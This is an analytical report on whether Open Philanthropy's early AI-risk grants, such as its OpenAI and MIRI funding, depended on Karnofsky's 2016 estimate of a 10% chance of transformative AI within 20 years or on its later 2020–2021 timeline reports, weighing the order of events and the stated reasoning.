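# Did Open Philanthropy's AI Funding Depend on Its Timeline Research?

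## The funder, its AI commitments and the reports in question

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) one of its major priorities in May 2016. In March 2017 it made its largest early grant in the field, $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. Its long reports on when very powerful AI might arrive came out only in 2020 and 2021, which raises the question of whether they influenced its funding or whether it used them only to check a view it had already acted on.

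### The organisation, its money and its decision-makers

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (co-founder of Facebook and Asana), and became an independent organisation in June 2017, three months after the OpenAI grant. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after all the events at issue.

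Nearly all the money came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, and the couple intend to spend most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Other donors contributed little until recently. In 2024, the first year Open Philanthropy worked seriously with them, they accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Alexander Berger, who by then ran the organisation, also wrote there of "advising" Good Ventures on how fast to spend. He conceded that the spread of grants across causes had never perfectly reflected his leadership's unconstrained recommendations, so the funders' own preferences mattered too.

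A few staff members had a great deal of influence at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky co-founded it and led it for many years before he left in 2024. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy deliberately put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers (the staff who run the grantmaking in a given field) when choosing strategies, causes and grants. In the longer document behind that post, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he compared this arrangement to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where a change in the leaders' worldview can change what the firm invests in.

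In an organisation run like that, asking whether research influenced a decision is close to asking what persuaded a handful of people, and much of that may never have been written down. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) admitted that his own view on timing rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations".

The AI commitments started small. In August 2015 GiveWell published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a "shallow investigation", which is an overview on which staff spend a fixed amount of time to decide whether an area deserves more. The same year Open Philanthropy co-funded a request for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI risk. The commitment declared in May 2016 went much further. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky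 called it a larger "bet" than the organisation was placing that year on any other cause, but a bet of senior staff time rather than money, with a formal review to follow in about a year. He warned that it could be a long time before large grants followed. Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant ten months later.

Most of the early programme was field-building. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious interventions to fund, so Open Philanthropy supported academic research, set up policy research institutions and paid to train people who might work on the problem. It also funded grantees who disagreed with one another about what the risks were.

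### What the terms mean

A *focus area* is a cause in which Open Philanthropy has decided to make grants over the long run. It chooses causes by three criteria: importance (how many are affected, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much a philanthropist's money can achieve). The expected date of a technology is not a criterion, but it can affect importance and tractability. A danger that may arrive within 20 years needs less discounting than one a century off, and safety research done now is less likely to be obsolete when the danger arrives.

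*Transformative AI* is Karnofsky's term, and he gave it two definitions in 2016. The rough one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. For the more detailed one, any of these would do:

- AI that could carry out all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that turns out to be the main driver of such a transition;
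- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

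*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a narrower idea than transformative AI. In the report by Tom Davidson listed below, it means programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Such AGI would probably be transformative, since it could do most jobs. But AI could be transformative without being AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enormously while being useless at many other tasks. One would therefore normally expect the probability of transformative AI by a given year to be higher than the probability of AGI by that year.

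A *timeline estimate* is a probability that transformative AI or AGI arrives by a given date. *The 2016 estimate*, which matters most for the early funding, is Karnofsky's judgement that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Open Philanthropy described its view of the odds as "very contentious" in a later note on how large a change it had in mind.

It is not quite clear whose estimate this was. Karnofsky wrote it in the first person singular, while Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that "we estimated" it. Yet Open Philanthropy, introducing an October 2024 list of its staff's writings on AI, said it had no institutional view on the subject. The ambiguity probably matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the process gave individuals so much weight and Karnofsky both made the estimate and set the priority.

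The later reports came from a research function that Open Philanthropy called *worldview investigations*. In a December 2016 post, it used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The research function followed two years later. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky described its job as finding the debatable views that drive the choice of causes, examining the arguments on both sides, and writing them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of being developed by 2036, which restates the 2016 estimate without its number. Open Philanthropy had already been acting on this premise for more than two years when it set out to examine it. Karnofsky added that he would count it a major benefit if the work changed his and his colleagues' minds.

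### The 2020–2021 reports

In April 2021 Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, announced that Open Philanthropy had published a number of reports on the likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades and on other topics relevant to its future funding priorities. With a further report that followed later that year, these are the ones at issue:

- Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), asks how much computing power would be enough to match what a human brain can do.
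- Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020, released as a draft), asks how much computation it might take to train a transformative model, and when a leading company or government could afford it.
- David Roodman's report on long-run economic growth (2020) asks what pattern the growth of the world economy has followed over history and where that pattern would lead.
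- Tom Davidson, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (March 2021), asks what date for AGI one would guess from the record of other technological developments, leaving the technical details of AI aside.
- Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), asks whether AI that could replace human workers in most jobs might make the economy grow about ten times as fast as rich countries have grown since 1900.

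Only some of these reports are strictly timeline research. Carlsmith's question is part of Cotra's, because her method needs an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, and Davidson's first report estimates the date by a separate method. The two reports on growth are more relevant to whether a change as large as the industrial revolution is plausible at all. Open Philanthropy made a similar distinction in the 2021 review, where it counted Carlsmith's report, Cotra's report and Davidson's report on priors as the work on transformative AI, and added that Roodman's "may help inform future funding priorities".

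### Order and dependence

The statement that Open Philanthropy's AI funding did not depend on its timeline research combines two claims. One is that the commitments came before the reports, and the dates are not in dispute. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority about four years before Carlsmith and Cotra published their reports, and had made the OpenAI grant more than three years before.

The other claim is about dependence, which dates can only partly settle. A decision depends on research if it would have been different without the research or with different findings. A 2016 decision cannot have depended on the findings of a 2020 report, but it could have depended on earlier, less formal work on the same question. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had spent a fair amount of time investigating timelines over the previous year. Open Philanthropy also made new plans for its AI programme each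 year, and any plan made after 2020 could in principle have drawn on the reports.

The two halves of that test, "absent" and "found otherwise", can also give different results. Suppose a funder intends to go on giving, has its main premise studied, and learns that the premise holds up. It would have given the same money without the study, but it might have cut the budget if the study had shown the premise to be badly wrong. So even if the reports were a check on a settled view, they could still have mattered to the funding, depending on whether anyone would have acted on a bad result.

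"Funding AI work" covers three decisions: whether to work on AI risk at all, how highly to rank it against other causes, and how much to spend on it. This report calls these the *levels of commitment*. Open Philanthropy's decisions could have depended on its timeline research at some levels but not others.

Karnofsky separated the first two himself. He wrote that if he had not held the 2016 estimate, AI "would probably still be a focus area", but that holding it was important to ranking the cause as highly as he planned to. In the companion post he added that even if he thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still consider the cause important enough for a focus area, but not for so high a priority that year. This is one man's hedged guess about what he would have done, but it is good evidence of its kind. He made it at the time, years before there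 were any reports whose influence he might have wanted to play up or down, and his was one of the few opinions that carried weight.

It does not reach the third level, spending, which depends on what there is to fund, whether there are staff to find it, and how fast Good Ventures wants to spend. In 2016 AI ranked at the top for staff time, while Karnofsky saw "relatively little" that was ready to fund. Berger described a similar gap in 2025, writing that timelines seemed to have shortened but that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster was still an open question, with the supply of good opportunities a major consideration. A shorter timeline might therefore raise a cause's budget without changing its rank, or leave the budget unchanged because there is nobody to hire.

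### Three readings of the record

On one reading, the funding came first. Open Philanthropy committed itself because the stakes looked enormous, few others were giving, and there seemed to be useful work to do. None of these reasons required a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and the reports then examined a position Open Philanthropy had already taken. This is an inference from the order of events and from Karnofsky's remark that AI would probably have been a focus area anyway. It gets some support from the October 2024 list, where Open Philanthropy explained that it began funding the field in part because AI "had the potential to be transformative", a claim about the size of AI's effects rather than their timing. The support is limited because the next sentence of that list refers to the arguments for a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

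On one reading, the 2016 estimate of AI timelines influenced the funding, but the later reports came too late to affect the original decision. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the estimate affected how the cause ranked. Extending this reading to the programme's existence contradicts what he wrote, and extending it to particular grants is an interpretation of the documents.

The later reports could not have informed Open Philanthropy's decisions of 2016 and 2017, but they may have informed how it ranked and funded AI work afterwards. The organisation's own plans partly support this. Karnofsky called worldview investigations one of the "key inputs into our cause prioritization" and expected to avoid major growth in total giving for the time being. But these plans show only that Open Philanthropy intended to use the research, and it is an inference that the research changed a budget.

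The three readings conflict less than they appear to. They could all be right if the first explains the decision to work on AI risk, the second how highly to rank it, and the third later spending. They conflict when applied to the same decision. The OpenAI grant is the hardest case because it was a decision about money, made under a priority that Karnofsky had announced mainly as a commitment of time.

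## The case that the funding came first

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, to the Future of Life Institute, in the summer of 2015, about five years before Carlsmith and Cotra released their reports. It made more than twenty other AI grants in between. The case that the funding came first rests on this order of events and on the reasons Open Philanthropy's staff gave at each step. Most of those reasons would apply whether transformative AI were 20 or 80 years away.

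### From candidate to priority, 2014–2016

In June 2014 Open Philanthropy was still a GiveWell project, and its staff were choosing which global catastrophic risks to focus on, meaning dangers that could change humanity's long-term course for the worse. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) ranked AI third, behind biosecurity and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and Berger guessed that AI would get less money than either. He argued for working on such risks in general because a catastrophe would be devastating and hardly anyone was paying to prevent one. He knew of no risk besides nuclear weapons and climate change that received more than single-digit millions of dollars a year from philanthropists. He also wrote that it was difficult or impossible to forecast confidently when advanced AI might arrive.

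Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he was much keener on the cause than Berger, because he thought the stakes justified work on AI even if the chance of achieving anything was fairly low. He hoped to make it a priority unless computer scientists turned out to have good reasons for doing so little about it. He wrote this almost two years before he published the 2016 estimate, and it is probably the clearest early sign that he did not need a forecast to take an interest.

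The shallow investigation had begun that January. GiveWell's staff already knew the arguments for worrying about AI and mainly wanted to learn why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with them. They interviewed several, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. They paused the investigation when they heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject for January 2015.

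Two representatives attended the conference, and an open letter that followed it convinced staff that many people with relevant expertise favoured research on the risks. In March Open Philanthropy (2015) called the cause "highly important and worthy of investment". It still ranked AI below biosecurity, partly because few people worked in the field and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to it, which might leave little for anyone else to fund. Staff were waiting to see what Musk's money would cover, which they could not have learned from a forecast of transformative AI.

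The Future of Life Institute used about $6 million of that money for a request for proposals. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. They found more promising proposals than the money would cover. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 after a review panel met in late June. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* gives August 2015 as the award date.

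Open Philanthropy valued the extra projects, and it also wanted the field's first formal request for proposals to go well so that the academics who had applied wouldn't be discouraged. In its write-up, it said little about timing except that AI might plausibly match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century".

GiveWell published the shallow investigation that same August. It included a short passage on timelines, based on surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial probability of machines that could do most human professions within 10 to 40 years. But GiveWell listed when such machines would arrive among the things it considered highly uncertain. It argued that extreme uncertainty, combined with plausibility and very large stakes, "favors preparing for potential risks", so its case for preparing did not depend on knowing the date.

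The argument depends on some view of timing, since a danger nobody expected for 500 years would hardly justify a grant in 2015. But "this century" is a much weaker premise than a 10% chance within 20 years, and Open Philanthropy could adopt it without doing its own forecasting.

By September GiveWell had raised AI's priority. Its *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) explained that interest in AI risk and the number of projects were growing fast enough that the cause might need a full-time specialist. Staff had already hired a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to look into what could be done.

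*Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (Karnofsky, 2016) then announced that Dewey would work on AI full-time and that Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would both put significant time into it. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but he set no such target for AI. He began publishing the reasoning behind the new priority on 6 May 2016.

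### The grants up to August 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep the goals of advanced AI in line with human values. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda and found the quality of its work hard to judge. It also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

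A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half the institute's budget. It did so mainly because a machine-learning researcher it trusted had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less. Its staff were still sceptical of MIRI's research overall. The new grant was more than seven times the size of the old one, and none of the stated reasons for the increase depends on when transformative AI will arrive.

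Two smaller grants from these years also went to organisations working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) describes a $32,000 grant to AI Impacts, a research group, for work on strategic questions. In May 2017 the Future of Life Institute received $100,000, mainly to run another request for technical research, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*.

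Meanwhile Open Philanthropy was trying to create an academic field. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as program officer, Dewey (2017) listed the biggest academic grants so far, including one to Russell and several other professors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and one to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Dewey also planned to offer a fellowship for PhD students that autumn. He reasoned that things would probably go better if, by the time transformative AI arrived, people had already spent years working on its risks and criticising one another's ideas.

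The same talk contains the best evidence that these grants did depend on timelines. Dewey said that a "major criterion" for the work was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years, and that Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if timelines were that short. But he also argued that training PhD students was among the best options on short timelines and obviously worthwhile if the field had many decades to grow. If he was right, a funder with no view on timing could have made much the same grants, so the grants are weak evidence of when Dewey's colleagues expected AGI to arrive.

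The programme also paid for work on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, lists 37 grants at least partly for this purpose, 20 of them from 2015 to 2019. Open Philanthropy supported the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. It also funded several Washington think tanks and, in 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

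The other 17 grants date from 2020. The list gives only years, so some of them may have come after Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy said that its annual spending on governance varied greatly with staff time and, above all, with the opportunities it happened to find, so the jump from two grants in 2019 to 17 in 2020 need not have been a response to the new research. To explain why it concentrated on transformative AI, it referred readers to Karnofsky's case of May 2016, although Carlsmith's report and Cotra's draft were already out.

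The AI grants to the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts whose amounts appear above total about $5.6 million, and the $30 million for OpenAI brings the sum to about $35.6 million. Open Philanthropy had certainly committed more than this before the first report appeared, because the sum leaves out the grants to Russell's and Bengio's groups and nearly all the governance work.

### Why Karnofsky came round

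When he made the case for the new priority, Karnofsky wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, but that "my biggest reservation has been tractability". He worried that work on such a distant and poorly understood technology could easily be futile. He was reassured partly by conversations about unsolved technical problems, which persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing "regardless of how long it will be" until transformative AI. He also thought that philanthropists were well placed to support a slowly growing field, and that having more trained people thinking about the risks would help even if the early research led nowhere.

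None of that needs a date. But he gave the 2016 estimate as another reason for his change of view on tractability.

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer account he published in September 2016, Karnofsky wrote that in 2007 he met members of what later became the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They introduced him to MIRI's concerns about AI. He found the subject fascinating but noticed that almost nobody with relevant credentials endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he took this as a sign that experts had strong objections they had not bothered to write down.

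By 2012 he had a guess at the main objection. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent" that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. He thought it might instead be a "tool" that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. He published a long critique of MIRI that made this argument.

Over the next three years he lost confidence that the experts had any such objection. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked in AI. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss those concerns.

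In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the critics convincing, and he saw none of them use his own distinction between tools and agents. The January 2015 conference convinced him that no established field of experts on the question existed, and that he had misread AI researchers' silence.

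Karnofsky also came to trust the effective altruism community's arguments more generally once he believed it had been right about AI before almost anyone else, and he wrote that this trust made him readier to work on AI. He was also sharing a house with Beckstead, who knew the community much better than he did. Karnofsky judged his changing social circle to be a relatively minor influence, but people are not the best judges of what influences them, and in May 2016 he had listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

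Karnofsky gives timelines one sentence in his account of how he came to prioritise AI, writing that over the course of 2015 he "significantly" changed his mind about "how soon we should expect transformative AI". He listed this with the Future of Life Institute grant and Dewey's survey of the field as developments that raised the cause's appeal "further". By his own dating, he accepted that the risk was real before he changed his mind about timelines. This is good evidence that he would have worked on AI risk in some form without the shorter timeline.

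It is much weaker evidence about how highly he would have ranked the cause. In March 2015 AI ranked below biosecurity, and about a year later it was due to get more senior staff time than any other cause. In between, Karnofsky changed his mind about timing, interest in the field grew, and Musk moved to OpenAI, after which Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Any of these could have moved AI up the list, and the order of events doesn't show which of them did.

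His two accounts also differ in emphasis. In May he said his main doubt had long been whether anything useful could be done, and in September he wrote mostly about what the experts' silence meant. The accounts are compatible, because he had assumed the experts' unstated objections were to spending money on the problem. Still, both are simplified recollections, and the September one covers nine years.

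### When work on the reports began

A report published in September 2020 could have influenced decisions made well before then, because research staff talk to their colleagues and Open Philanthropy was often slow to publish. In March 2015 it said it had been prioritizing investigation over public write-ups.

The shallow investigation shows that publication dates can be misleading. GiveWell published it in August 2015, about three months after Open Philanthropy had promised the Future of Life Institute at least $1 million. But staff had started it 19 months before publication, and they were considering a grant only because of what they had learned from it and from the conference.

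For the 2020–2021 reports, the important dates are when the work started and when colleagues could first have seen results. The start date is easiest to establish for Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* records conversations that Carlsmith had with Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, between autumn 2019 and spring 2020 for its investigation of the brain's computing power. So Carlsmith had started about a year before publication, and perhaps earlier, since he consulted more than 30 experts in all, according to his announcement of 8 September 2020. In the full report, dated three days later, he explains that he did the work to inform Open Philanthropy's thinking about timelines.

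Cotra's start date is less clear. She released her draft in September 2020, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed her, says she has done AI-related research and strategy since 2018, which suggests she started the report that year at the earliest. Davidson's and Roodman's reports were probably not started before 2018 either, because they belong to the same research programme, which Open Philanthropy set up around the end of that year. Roodman's start date is the least certain, because he had been researching other subjects for the organisation since at least 2015.

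Even allowing generously for unpublished drafts, the reports cannot have caused the early commitments. The Future of Life Institute grant, the May 2016 declaration and both MIRI grants came before Cotra began working on AI and at least two years before the first sign of Carlsmith's project.

Publication dates do not show that later grants, such as the governance grants of 2020, were independent of the research. By early 2020 Carlsmith had been collecting expert views for months, Cotra may well have had a draft, and both worked for the organisation deciding on the grants. The same applies to renewals. MIRI's three-year grant of 2017, for example, would have run out in about 2020, and Open Philanthropy then had to decide whether to continue it.

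The early decisions may still have drawn on less formal timeline work. In May 2016 Karnofsky said that staff had spent the previous couple of months working with technical advisers on the likely timing of transformative AI, and that they expected to continue.

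## The case that an earlier timeline estimate carried the decision

Open Philanthropy had done some timeline research by the time it made AI a priority, though much less formally than in its 2020 and 2021 reports. One researcher had written up what surveys, hardware trends and old predictions suggested about AI timelines, and Karnofsky had spent months discussing the question with a few young AI scientists. Karnofsky based the 2016 estimate on this work, and he wrote that the estimate was important to how highly he ranked the cause.

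### The estimate

Karnofsky published the two-part estimate on 6 May 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, with moderate robustness, and at 1% or more, with high robustness. By this he meant that he was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a maximally thorough investigation would still give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

Both figures are minimums. Karnofsky gave no date by which he thought transformative AI more likely than not, and in the companion post he wrote that it was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He made AI a priority because he thought the chance of transformative AI coming soon was too large to ignore, though he wasn't predicting that it would.

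He chose a 20-year window because he thought philanthropists were good at supporting organisations and research fields while they slowly grow. That support can take decades to produce results, so he considered a danger 20 years away "urgent" for a funder of this kind.

Karnofsky also wanted to show that he was not acting on a tiny probability. In the account of his changes of mind that Open Philanthropy published that September, he recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had argued, roughly, that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made MIRI the best charity. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging", and he had rejected it in his 2012 critique of MIRI.

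In May 2016 Karnofsky argued that his own case was different, because he had investigated the question and 10% was large enough for him to distinguish from lower probabilities. For comparison, he estimated a probability of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

### Surveys, hardware and old predictions

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He did no new literature search, because he had followed the small field closely since 2011, and he relied heavily on the work of AI Impacts.

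Muehlhauser found serious faults in nearly every survey of expert opinion. Most respondents were not AI scientists, or they were enthusiasts for the idea, or the organisers had not chosen them by any objective criterion. The exception was a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, and the means were 2034, 2072 and 2168.

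The scientists' median and mean dates for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence were both within 20 years of 2016. Karnofsky thought high-level machine intelligence was mostly a more demanding standard than transformative AI, so the scientists might have given an earlier date for transformative AI.

Muehlhauser still had "major reservations" about the survey. He suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could study. Scientists who answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. They may also have overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field, which would make their dates too late. He also worried that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because they see no clear path to it arriving sooner and would feel overconfident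 giving a later date.

The other common method was to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then work out when computers that powerful would be affordable. The answers Muehlhauser collected ranged from "already", at about $3 an hour, to as late as 2087. He placed very little weight on any of them because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and because most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Open Philanthropy's main timeline work of 2020, by Carlsmith and Cotra, started from the same comparison with the brain that Muehlhauser had given little weight in 2016.

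Muehlhauser said people knew "very little" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. He gave a 70% chance that it was between 10 and 120 years away, and called even that estimate unstable. Karnofsky couldn't have derived his 10% estimate from this range, because Muehlhauser didn't say how much of the probability fell in the first 20 years.

Another objection was that AI researchers had raised false alarms before. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed histories of the field and many of the original predictions. He found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years.

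But Muehlhauser also found that people often exaggerate the hype of that period. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks.

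Karnofsky concluded that researchers had clearly overestimated the pace of progress in at least one period, and admitted that he and his colleagues might well have believed them at the time. He discounted researchers' optimism somewhat but did not think one such period was strong evidence against his 10% estimate. This reasoning addresses an objection but gives no reason for 10% in particular.

Karnofsky said surveys and trends were not his main inputs. He put them first in his post because he thought many readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence, but he gave "much more weight" to what came after.

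### The talks with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt

A long series of discussions followed with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three machine-learning researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. They discussed what AI still could not do and how hard it would be to develop those abilities.

The timeline depended heavily on whether progress would need a huge number of specialised insights or only a few general ones. If reading papers, choosing research questions and designing experiments each need a different kind of algorithm, an AI scientist is probably a long way off. If one method with small changes can handle all of them, progress on that method could bring many abilities at once. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either possibility, but that recent results supported the second more than older ones had.

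Those results came from deep learning, a general way of fitting very complex models to data. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Speech recognition had improved similarly. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that deep learning and perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for transformative AI.

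To test this idea, the advisers spent several months listing "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy invited them to its offices with three other early-career researchers, and all six continued refining the list.

Karnofsky came away from their discussions thinking that the number of core problems was not clearly large, and that several might share a solution. Further work on deep learning might solve some of them. He saw none that clearly needed many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps that would involve long delays for experiments and regulators. He acknowledged that the six might have missed many problems, and that one they had identified, learning from unlabelled data, could prove hard enough to slow the field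 dramatically.

Karnofsky then wrote that the combined views of the people working on the list "would point to a 10% or greater probability" within 20 years, the same figure as his own. He thought the surveys and trends reinforced this view but gave "relatively little to go on". The 10% therefore seems to have come mainly from the judgement of about half a dozen researchers, who had discussed the question more carefully than survey respondents normally do.

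Muehlhauser had described a similar method in his review. A forecaster lists what current systems lack and guesses the soonest anyone could supply it. Muehlhauser had never seen anyone base that guess on much more than intuition. The advisers made their list more carefully, but they still had to guess how long the problems would take to solve.

### What the estimate changed

In both posts, Karnofsky said what he would have done without the estimate. In the first, he wrote that AI "would probably still be a focus area", but that holding this view was important for Open Philanthropy to "prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to". In the second, he wrote that even with a negligible chance within 20 years, AI would be "important enough to be a focus area", but that Open Philanthropy "would not be prioritizing it as highly".

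If he judged himself correctly, the decision to work on AI risk at all therefore did not depend on the estimate. He said this was true even if the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was negligible. Transformative AI could be very unlikely by then and still quite likely within the century, so his position isn't a return to Pascal's mugging.

His ranking of the cause did depend on the timeline estimate. The first statement is more useful here because it covers chances that are low but not negligible. If he had settled on 5%, for instance, he would no longer have held the view he called important to the ranking. But he didn't say how far AI would have fallen from the top, and it might have come second or last.

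The estimate affected two of Open Philanthropy's three criteria. Under importance, Karnofsky argued that the stakes were high enough to outweigh a discount of the form "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". A lower probability would have meant a larger discount.

On tractability, he had long given weight to the argument that today's technical work would be irrelevant by the time AI became transformative, because AI would change so much before then. He thought this argument was much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He also had another reason to think technical work was worthwhile on any timeline, so the estimate only partly explains why he changed his mind about tractability.

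Neither statement mentions how much to spend, but the estimate probably affected spending indirectly. Karnofsky normally preferred causes with plenty of grants ready to make and little work for staff, and AI was the opposite. He made an exception because he thought the case for AI was strong enough, and he expected the extra staff time to speed up the search for good grants "considerably". If the estimate got AI more staff time, it probably also helped Open Philanthropy find good grants sooner.

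The estimate probably had less effect on which projects Open Philanthropy funded. Karnofsky wanted to support work that would be useful in many scenarios "rather than trying to make precise predictions". That fits the early programme, much of which would have made sense whether timelines were short or long.

### Could the research have come out differently?

The ranking depended on research only if the estimate also depended on what the research found. Karnofsky listed findings that would have lowered his estimate. He could have assigned "a much lower probability" if the advisers had found more core problems or more varied ones, or had given lower odds themselves. Less importantly, he would have thought quite differently if surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades from matching the brain's processing power.

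These conditions are specific enough to take seriously, and some could easily have turned out differently in 2016. Three different advisers might have produced a longer list. By Karnofsky's account, a longer list could have lowered his estimate and therefore the cause's rank.

He also thought the estimate was very unlikely to fall below 10% without much more investigation or new information, which would take at least 6 to 12 months. He did not expect to find a solid justification for a lower figure within six months, but thought he might find one within a year with enough effort. Open Philanthropy's 2020–2021 reports came much closer to the thorough investigation he had in mind, so they tested his prediction.

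In the same post, Karnofsky promised more work on forecasting, including a look at how accurate past long-term technology predictions had been. In October 2019, Muehlhauser reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was hard to learn much of value from old forecasting exercises. Forecasters had often been too imprecise for anyone to judge whether they had been right. This gave Karnofsky little reason to move the estimate in either direction.

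Karnofsky dated his change of view on timelines to 2015, so some of the written research came too late to have caused it. Muehlhauser substantially revised his section on hardware trends in April 2016 and added one on past forecasts in May, the month of the announcement. When the two posts appeared, the advisers had been working on their list for only "several months". Conversation and reading probably changed Karnofsky's view in 2015, and the written work then helped him check and explain it.

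### Objections

Outsiders could not check the evidence that counted most. Karnofsky left the researchers to decide whether to publish their list of core problems, and he did not describe their individual views. He conceded that he could not expect to be highly convincing. Readers could verify his use of surveys and trends, he thought, but these alone would not justify the 10% figure. To share his view of the core problems, they would have to become experts or build "high-trust relationships" with experts.

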